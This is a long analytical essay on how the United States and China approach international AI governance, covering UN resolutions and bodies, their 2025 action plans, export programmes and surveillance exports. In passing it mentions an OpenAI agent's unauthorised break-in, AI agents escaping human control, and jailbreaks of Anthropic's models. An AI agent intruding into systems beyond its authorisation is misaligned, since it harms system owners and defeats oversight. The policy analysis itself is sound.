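By late 2026 the United States and China were each deciding alone which AI technology was too dangerous to export. The two governments have never agreed on who should write rules that cover many countries.

Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for international AI rules because every state has a seat there. The Biden administration worked mostly with like-minded states, chiefly rich democracies. It agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers with the other G7 countries in 2023, and in November 2024 it launched a network of government AI safety institutes whose ten founding members did not include China. The Trump administration rejects any global governance of AI.

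None of the three has kept strictly to its position on the UN's role. Biden's diplomats wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, China has founded an AI organisation outside the UN, and Trump's officials have signed up dozens of countries to American principles.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote, and no state has to follow its resolutions. On 21 March 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI introduced by the United States, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to a UN summary of the meeting, the US representative who introduced it spoke of AI's many existential challenges. The resolution encourages governments to promote testing of AI systems before use, ways for outsiders to report misuse and incidents, and labels for AI-made content. It also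 calls on them to stop using any system that is impossible to operate in line with human rights law.

The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July. It is mainly about how richer countries should help poorer ones, such as by training staff, setting up joint laboratories and paying for infrastructure. It mentions risks only briefly.

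| | Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Sponsors | 123 countries, including China | More than 140 countries; the United States supported it |
| Main aim | Safe AI that helps development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Human rights | A separate paragraph, with a call to stop using systems that violate them | Several general references |
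| Sharing technology | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Role of the UN | It "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | "Central and coordinating", but in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote. China was not among the 55 countries that first sponsored the American draft, but it joined later. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that after the July resolution passed, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". Although the two governments publicly supported each other's resolutions, they argued in private at the Geneva talks, held between the two adoptions, where the United States complained of Chinese misuse of AI and China complained of American repression.

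Supporting them was cheap. Neither resolution touches weapons, and no American company has to hand over technology on terms it has not agreed to.

Fu still used the Chinese text to criticize US policy. It calls on all countries to provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and he told reporters that a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI did not foster such an environment. The phrase had already appeared in the American resolution, in a weaker passage about the need for collaboration, so Washington could hardly object when China's drafters turned it into a direct request.

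Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. But the Chinese resolution supports a central role for the UN only in development cooperation, probably because Chinese negotiators accepted narrower wording to keep American support. The American resolution arguably gave the UN more to do on AI safety than the Chinese one did.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

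In September 2024, governments promised in the UN's Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report assessing existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no power to make rules. Its purpose is to exchange good practice and "build common approaches", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

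The United States let this resolution pass without a vote, though it could have demanded one. At the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. They may have thought the AI text was too weak to be worth opposing.

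The American position hardened within a month. On 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

In February 2026, the United States demanded an Assembly vote on appointing the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American objection that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, added that her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection process had not been transparent. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*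 (2026) notes that the panel has two American and two Chinese members, and that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The Assembly had asked the panel to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, so China, like the United States, was trying to change the panel's work, though in more polite terms.

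#### What the 2026 Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States had voted against the panel and called the Dialogue an overreach, but it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as working-level participation.

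In its first report, presented there, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise its evidence.

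The meeting produced no treaty or rules. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the discussions. The meeting also produced a proposal, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", to link existing AI initiatives without creating a regulator above governments. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, but adds that the process cannot bind the United States or China. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that.

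Chinese state media overstated the result. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) attributed the demand in its headline to the Dialogue as a whole, although the two days of speeches had not ended in a collective decision. Xinhua's Chinese-language report also quoted Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, who said while presenting part of the findings that China was using the UN to build AI capacity in developing countries, and that open-source AI suited their needs.

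Panel members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity. Song may believe what he said, and Xinhua had an obvious reason to highlight it. But he praised his own government and recommended the kind of model that Chinese companies export, which is what Lovelace had warned about.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China opened its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at an APEC summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Asia Times counted 28 nations, mostly developing countries, that formed AI partnerships with China at the conference, so the 29th signatory is presumably China. China's planning agency also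 published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

Chinese officials describe the Shanghai organisation as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. If that is right, it need not compete with the UN, which could settle principles while the organisation arranged training and access to models. Tanner and colleagues are more sceptical and think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure.

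The sceptics have the better argument. China has one vote in the General Assembly and must bargain with America's allies over every paragraph, as it did in 2024. It will have much more influence over the agenda of an organisation that it proposed and hosts, and whose members it recruited. Beijing probably means what it says about the UN, where most governments share its interest in capacity building, but it has also prepared for the possibility that the UN achieves little.

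### What Washington rejects and what it joins

The Trump administration has joined several international arrangements on AI. Nine days after voting against the UN panel, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The US statement on pro-growth AI policy, issued in June 2026 under the Pax Silica supply chain initiative, has 35 signatories, a few more than China's agreement in Shanghai the following month.

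Lovelace had also promised support for "like-minded nations working together" on AI, a phrase Biden's diplomats could have used. The United States therefore still works in selected groups under Trump, but for a different purpose. Biden's groups spent much of their time on testing and safety, while Trump's focus mainly on supply chains and spreading American technology.

American officials object to any body that might supervise the United States. After the Washington summit in September 2026, Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies it chairs in 2026, not to govern AI. Small states have no majority in the G20, and the group works by consensus, so nobody can outvote Washington there. The American objection therefore goes beyond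 the UN's voting system.

Trump repeated this position on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, a few hours before he met Xi, but news reports quote a key word differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI. An Associated Press report by Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), also quotes "globalist". A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

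The difference matters because a president who opposes only "globalist" regulation, rather than "robust" regulation, could still accept strict American laws. "Globalist" is probably right, since it appears in two reports and is closer to Kratsios's language. In the same speech, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, and he did not suggest that other countries should help.

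### The case for the UN and the case against it

The best argument for the UN is that AI affects people whose governments have almost no say in how companies build it. If the panel's figures are right, two countries control about nine-tenths of the most powerful computing. According to Chatham House, other countries often have to choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. Rules written only in Washington and Beijing would tend to suit those who sell these systems. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to lead the Dialogue as an effort to move influence away from the Western countries that dominated earlier forums.

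Inclusion also has a practical use. Investigators of the attack on the Texas hospital would need help from the gang's country, and its government is more likely to help if it took part in writing the rules.

The UN is slow, however. Twenty-two months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, and another ten will pass before the second. At the rate the panel reported, the tasks that agents can handle will grow roughly three to six times as large in those ten months. The panel reviewed the OpenAI agent's July 2026 break-in two months later, in September, which is quick for a scientific assessment but too late to help a company under attack.

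Most of the UN panel's members are specialists, and one of its co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI. Critics who say that the UN lacks expertise are therefore only partly right. However, the UN lacks access to companies' models, and the panel mostly has to rely on what companies and other researchers publish. The American testing centre, CAISI, has agreements to evaluate models from five leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

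American officials also worry about voting at the UN, where developing countries often negotiate as the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes more than two-thirds of the General Assembly. The vote of 117 to 2 is weak evidence that Beijing controls the majority, since America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted with the majority. The consultations before the Geneva meeting are better evidence for the American concern. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first.

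A UN process that follows governments' wishes would probably spend more time on computers and training for poor countries than on AI agents that escape human control. That focus would be legitimate, because most countries need the computers and training more urgently. It would also suit China's agenda better than America's, without Beijing having to pressure anyone.

A majority in the General Assembly cannot force the United States to do anything. Lovelace's complaint that the UN wants to "dictate" AI governance is hard to reconcile with a panel that refuses even to make recommendations. The more reasonable American worry is that voluntary UN language can eventually end up in other countries' laws, which American companies then have to obey. That is a reason for the United States to help draft the language, as the Biden administration did in 2024. The UN seems a good place to agree on vocabulary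 and organise help for poorer countries, but a bad one to handle an emergency between two governments.

### A step toward wider rules, or a substitute for them

According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a reporter asked Guo Jiakun on 28 September 2026 whether the new dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo expressed support for the UN but did not answer yes or no. Beijing believes two-party talks can be a step toward rules that cover every country. Washington sees them as a substitute for such rules, because it believes the two countries with the most powerful models can deal with the dangers directly, without involving others.

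Talks between two rivals have led to wider rules before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries negotiated changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty the next year. Chinese diplomats might see this as a model for AI, while Kratsios would see it as an example of the drift he warned against.

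This disagreement could affect even a modest technical agreement. Suppose the two governments defined an AI incident as an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign computer system. China could present that definition at the UN session in New York in May 2027 as the common position of the two leading AI powers. Other governments might then propose adding disinformation, job losses or a sudden cut-off of chips. An American negotiator who foresaw this would prefer vague wording or an unpublished understanding. A Chinese negotiator could not easily promise to keep the definition between the two countries, because China has told the developing world that everyone should have a say.

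Kratsios fears that the dialogue will lead to rules over the United States, but some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. Chen Xia, the columnist whom Asia Times quoted before the September summit, argued that Washington was using the talks to push through global rules of its own that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage.

This dispute mostly does not affect the incident channel, because two governments can warn each other without any general rule. It does affect limits on dangerous open-weight models. If the United States and China both stopped their companies from publishing models that can attack banks, a developer in a third country could still publish one, so the agreement would not protect anyone for long. The two governments would need other countries to adopt the same limits, and they have no agreed way to ask them.

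## The American and Chinese action plans of July 2025

In July 2025, both governments explained how they hoped to win other countries' support. The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July, and three days later China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* starkly contrasts Washington's competitive plan with Beijing's collaborative one. The contrast is real, but it partly reflects the kinds of document the two governments chose to write.

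### A work programme and an appeal to the world

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump ordered in January 2025, lists tasks for the federal government. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it was written by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Each short statement of aims comes with recommended actions, most of which name a lead agency. The plan is not a law and gives private companies no direct orders. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

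The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen short points addressed to the whole world. It calls on governments, companies, research institutions and individual citizens to act, often in sentences that begin "We need to". It is unclear who "we" are, because the text has no signatories, the ministry names the conference as the publisher, and *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a commentary in China Daily, credits China and unspecified "global partners". The plan assigns no tasks to Chinese ministries and sets no deadline or budget.

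Governments write more bluntly about rivals when instructing their own officials than when inviting foreigners to cooperate, so some of the difference in tone would exist even if Washington and Beijing had the same aims. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with China's domestic AI strategy of 2017, which, as Emmie Hine writes for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treated AI as a pillar of national strength. The Chinese plan is more comparable to the speech in New Delhi in which Kratsios offered other governments "real AI sovereignty".

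Still, the White House knew that foreigners would read its plan, and it chose to open with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance rather than soften the language for allies.

### The two texts compared

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "achieve global dominance" in AI | To develop AI as "an international public good" |
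| Audience | Agencies, for "near-term execution by the Federal government" | "All stakeholders", from governments to individual citizens |
| Risk | "Novel national security risks", such as cyberattacks and weapons; theft of technology | "Misuse and abuse"; bias; threats to privacy and data security; energy use |
| Open models | They have "geostrategic value"; developers decide whether to release them | "Cross-border open-source communities", with technical safety guidelines |
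| Standards | The country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" | An "inclusive normative framework", with a role for international standards bodies |
| Exports or sharing of technology | The "full AI technology stack" for allies; export controls against adversaries | "Reduce and remove technology barriers"; open flow of "non-sensitive" technology |
| International bodies | Use them to "counter authoritarian influence" | "Take the U.N. as the main channel" |
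| The rival country | China, by name in a few places and otherwise among "foreign adversaries" | No country named; an appeal to "global solidarity" |
| Means of enforcement | Federal funding and purchasing, export controls, "secondary tariffs" | None; the plan is "calling on all parties" to act |

Hine counts only three substantive references to China in the American plan, fewer than its reputation suggests. In one, which comes close to admiration, the White House writes that China has rapidly built out its grid while American electricity capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. But the plan describes AI as a race from the first page, and China is clearly the other competitor.

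China's plan names no country, though the "technology barriers" it wants removed must include American chip controls. It is milder than China's 2023 initiative, dropping that document's complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures." Beijing may have wanted to avoid scaring off potential partners or to protect a bargain with Washington. Hine notes that the United States had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in return for easier access to rare earths.

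The two plans take similar positions on open models. The White House wants "leading open models founded on American values" and thinks such models could become global standards in business and research. China wants to share open-source tools across borders and make them compatible. Both governments expect users who build on an open model to stay with it, and neither plan discusses the risk that criminals might download one. A joint limit on publishing powerful models would therefore conflict with policies that both governments adopted in the same week.

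The plans disagree more plainly about energy. The White House promises to "reject radical climate dogma" and build power plants and data centres faster. China proposes low-power chips and joint standards for how efficiently AI uses energy and water. The difference has hardly mattered in the talks, where neither side has made public demands about AI's environmental impact.

### The American technology stack

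A technology stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs. The White House lists hardware, models, software, applications and standards, and wants to export all of them to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". If a health ministry in Kenya wanted AI to read chest scans, one group of American companies could supply the chips, the model, the security and the program that doctors use. The ministry would not have to assemble the parts itself, which is attractive to a government with few engineers. Switching to a Chinese supplier later would also be expensive.

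That second effect is the purpose of the policy. The American plan calls a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send countries to America's rivals, and it aims to stop those rivals from making American allies dependent on them. Chinese companies were already competing for the same customers. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "AI in a box" packages from Alibaba and Huawei, which the companies say combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pre-trained models for less technically sophisticated markets.

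The White House's offer to allies comes with a demand that they copy American export controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies may not. If allies backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A country that takes the American stack is therefore also under pressure to side with the United States in the chip dispute, which gives Beijing some reason to see the alliance as one of the exclusive groups it complained about in 2023.

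#### From the plan to the first packages

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in the same month as the plan. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. Companies could apply from April to the end of June, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced 78 applications. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported that this was three times what officials had expected and that they worried about having too few staff.

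On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in the American SI Exports programme, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The programme's name had previously used "AI" instead of "SI". The department issued its rule against Chinese companies renting American chips on the same day. Together, the two actions narrowed China's access to American computing and widened other countries' choice of American products.

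Each group had to offer hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The companies get faster export reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five.

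The programme could easily end up helping with sales that would have happened anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) made this criticism in June and urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft. The November list gives the criticism some support, because Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The second phase looks even more likely to have this problem. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes its groups as responses to "a specific, identified export opportunity", which suggests that a company has already found the customer.

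A week after naming the groups, the U.S. Department of Commerce made a separate deal with Qatar's government. According to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal includes rules on who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely, and how operators must check their customers. American officials will monitor compliance.

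Kratsios had told the governments in New Delhi that American technology would be theirs. In Qatar, however, American operators would run two-thirds of the chips, and the rest would be under American supervision. This is a reasonable precaution against smuggling, but it gives Qatar only weak ownership of the technology.

Another complication is that many parts of the "American" stack come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China, as Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, points out in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*. He also warns that Southeast Asian countries do not want to choose one system, and that heavy pressure to avoid Chinese technology could push them towards it. The November chip rule is a test of that warning because it added licence requirements for four Southeast Asian countries just as American diplomats received their new menu.

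### Countering Chinese influence in international bodies

The American plan has a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which names six bodies, including the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The White House argues that too many of their efforts on AI have favoured burdensome regulation, promoted vague "codes of conduct" whose cultural agendas conflict with American values, or reflected pressure from Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

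Only the last complaint is about China. The first two apply at least as well to Europe and to the Biden administration, which had backed the G7's code of conduct. The heading makes a disagreement among democracies about regulation look like part of the contest with China.

Standards matter commercially because a company whose methods become the norm does not have to redesign its products, while its competitors may. A technical standard for facial recognition can also determine which kinds of surveillance are easy to do with a camera system. The concern about Chinese companies is therefore reasonable, even if it does not fit well with the other two.

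The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values. It does not call for American diplomats to leave them. It also supports "like-minded nations working together", the phrase Lauren Lovelace repeated when she explained the American vote against the UN's scientific panel.

China's plan supports a role for the ITU and two other international standards organisations, and calls for industry to help write technical standards more quickly. It treats the ITU as a place to build consensus, while the American plan treats it as a place to resist Chinese influence, so both governments have reason to keep sending engineers to its meetings.

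### What China offered other countries

The Chinese plan covers more subjects than the American plan's international chapter, but in much less detail. It makes offers in four main areas.

China's plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, with support for the Global South (broadly, the world's poorer countries). It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system", which could let a university in Ghana, for example, combine or compare computing services from different suppliers. The plan does not specify who would write the standard.

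A model trained mostly on English and Chinese text may serve speakers of Amharic or Lao badly. China proposes joint, high-quality data sets, more diverse training material and perhaps a global platform for sharing data. It wants data to flow in a "lawful, orderly and free" way. The terms "lawful" and "orderly" give each government wide discretion to stop the flow, in keeping with cyber sovereignty.

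To expand AI capacity in developing countries, the Chinese plan encourages "leading countries" in AI, which include the United States, to build infrastructure with them, set up joint laboratories and train people. It does not specify how much China would spend.

On safety, China's plan calls for risk assessments, tiers of oversight for different levels of risk, better testing, and research into making AI easier to interpret. It also calls for governments to share information about threats and develop emergency responses, and for systems that trace AI services to prevent "misuse and abuse". Xi used those two words with Trump fourteen months later. China also proposed shared emergency responses well before the incident channel of September 2026, although it first offered them to all countries.

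The most useful safety proposal for the current talks is in the Chinese plan's section on capacity building, which suggests platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, under which one country would accept another's test results. Washington and Beijing are far from doing this. Each would first need to know how the other tests its models, which is roughly what Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover.

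### American safety and Chinese self-interest

The American plan includes safety measures that the usual contrast with the Chinese plan leaves out. Five months after JD Vance dismissed talk of AI safety in Paris, the White House wrote that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to trust where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and on methods to control AI systems. It also told agencies to add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyber incidents.

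The American plan assigns CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. One reason, the White House argues, is that America leads in AI, so its adversaries' models will probably soon pose the same dangers as its own. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, a test of an American model in January shows roughly what a Chinese one might do by September. CAISI is also meant to look for backdoors in foreign models and test Chinese ones for political bias.

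The American plan's biosecurity section is more specific than anything in the Chinese plan. Scientists can order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it, and a terrorist advised by an AI model might do the same. Screening means checking each order for dangerous genetic sequences and verifying the customer. The White House wants to require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen, and to enforce that requirement rather than take suppliers at their word. It also wants suppliers to share information, so that a suspicious customer rejected by one company cannot simply order from another.

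DNA screening would work only if foreign suppliers did it as well. The plan calls for cooperation with "allies and partners" to achieve that but does not mention China, although a terrorist could order from a Chinese company. Screening seems an obvious subject for the two governments' talks because it involves no chips, gives neither country a military advantage, and protects both from the same people.

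The Chinese plan calls in general terms for "controllability" but does not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. The omission is weak evidence of what Chinese officials feared, because within two months their standards committee, TC260, listed both dangers in its framework for companies. Beijing evidently thought that an appeal to developing countries should focus on what those countries wanted from AI.

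China also stood to gain from the help it offered. Chinese companies would be among the main sellers at the "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry" that the plan lists as a form of capacity building. Compatible open-source tools would help Chinese models spread, and a common computing standard could make it easier for customers to use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the body that coordinates American standards, also attributes to China an ambition to shape the rules for everyone.

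A hospital in Laos can still benefit from a cheap Chinese model even if China benefits too, and the American export programme rests on the same idea. Washington openly says it wants other countries to depend on its technology, while Beijing presents a similar commercial interest as service to humanity.

### What the two governments had done by late 2026

The American plan is easier to check because it assigns tasks. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divided the plan into 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of progress on each by 27 August 2026.

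| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

About six in ten recommendations had therefore produced at least part of the intended result. This measure is generous, because most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, calls for funding applications and new programmes. The Wilson Center found that departments did best on recommendations they could complete by publishing a document, and less well on those that needed construction, money from Congress or a foreign government's agreement. A third of the recommendations had no public evidence of action, though some of them may have led to secret work.

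Testing has gone fairly well. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it has also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The public record does not show whether other agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect power stations.

The US administration lists biological weapons among AI's main dangers, but after a year it had not finished its most concrete safeguard against them. The Wilson Center found neither the new enforcement nor the system for sharing information about suspicious customers. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federally funded research, but it relies on suppliers to attest that they follow the rules, which is the weakness the White House had promised to fix.

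The administration also went beyond its own plan, which had treated the release of a model as fundamentally the developer's choice. In June 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported ways to "jailbreak" its newest system, meaning to trick it into ignoring its developer's restrictions. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House's response to security flaws had departed from the plan and unsettled markets.

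The Chinese plan assigns no tasks, so nobody can audit it in the same way. Within about a month of its release, the UN created two of the things it called for, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI. China supported both, but many other governments had worked on them too.

China's planning agency and other departments issued a second action plan in July 2026, when China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the plan calls for trusted "data spaces" in selected sectors, where organisations in different countries could exchange data securely. It also promises cooperation between industries and more training for developing countries. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a separate plan on AI ethics, which China's industry ministry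 helped guide and which calls for cooperation on managing risks.

Unlike the 2025 plan, the second plan assigns responsibility to named departments, but parts of it have barely changed. According to Fudan University's summary, one of its initiatives advocates open platforms for sharing best practices and cooperating on AI safety, which the 2025 plan advocated in almost the same words. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) also describes a collection of ten stories about Chinese AI projects with foreign partners. It was the third such annual collection, so some of this cooperation began before the 2025 plan and would probably have continued without it.

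In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies. This was compatible with the promise in its 2025 plan of an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. The controls are harder to reconcile with the plan's call to remove technology barriers, unless Beijing meant only other countries' barriers.

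## Human rights, surveillance and democratic values

American criticism of Chinese AI is partly moral. Officials and members of Congress object that the Chinese government uses AI to watch and repress its own people, that Chinese companies sell surveillance tools to other governments, and that Chinese developers build political censorship into their models. Speakers in Washington often group these complaints under the term "authoritarian AI", although the practices harm different people: minorities in China, citizens of countries that buy the tools, and anyone who uses a Chinese model, including Americans.

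### Surveillance in Xinjiang

In October 2019, during Trump's first term, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which meant American exporters needed a licence to supply them. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uighurs live. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software.

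The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked all 28 entities it listed to "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The bureau accused the police of acting against American foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling them to do so. Officials would normally refuse licences for exports to these entities, but would consider a few categories case by case, such as equipment that protects against chemical and biological agents.

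The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this seemed to be the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled goods. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, nevertheless justified the decision by pointing to the technology's origins. In Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*, he says that nobody should use technologies "fostered in an environment of individual liberty and free enterprise" to repress defenceless minorities.

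The listing limited Hikvision's purchases from Americans but did not restrict its sales to Chinese police, so it was better suited to keeping American technology out of the abuses than to ending them.

A listing is also hard to bargain away. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so Bessent could not offer Beijing a removal on the Treasury's authority alone. Washington has still traded part of this policy by suspending the affiliates rule after the Busan summit. That rule had applied whether the original reason for a listing was missiles or Xinjiang.

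### Surveillance tools sold abroad

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, while American companies supplied 32. He also found that about half of advanced democracies used such systems.

Those numbers support the claim that China is the leading supplier, but not the broader claim that it exports dictatorship. Buyers can use the same camera network to find missing children or protest organisers, depending largely on their laws and courts. American officials have better evidence against particular sales. In December 2022 the Commerce Department blacklisted another Chinese camera maker, Tiandy, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American-made items. A year earlier Biden started an initiative with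 Australia, Denmark and Norway to coordinate export controls on tools that governments use for repression.

This complaint fits poorly into talks between the United States and China because the buyer usually isn't part of them. If Uganda's police want Huawei cameras, Beijing can answer that the sale is business between two sovereign countries, and Uganda may well agree.

### Political censorship in models

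The best-known official test is the evaluation of DeepSeek that CAISI, the American testing centre, published in September 2025, as the White House's action plan had instructed. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The political part had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The evaluators looked for Communist Party narratives they considered inaccurate or misleading, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models.

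The underlying rates are less dramatic than the multiple. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 followed such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. At those rates, an American asking in English would seldom have encountered such a narrative.

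CAISI repeated the exercise in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI used a larger set of questions this time, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap between languages was again wide.

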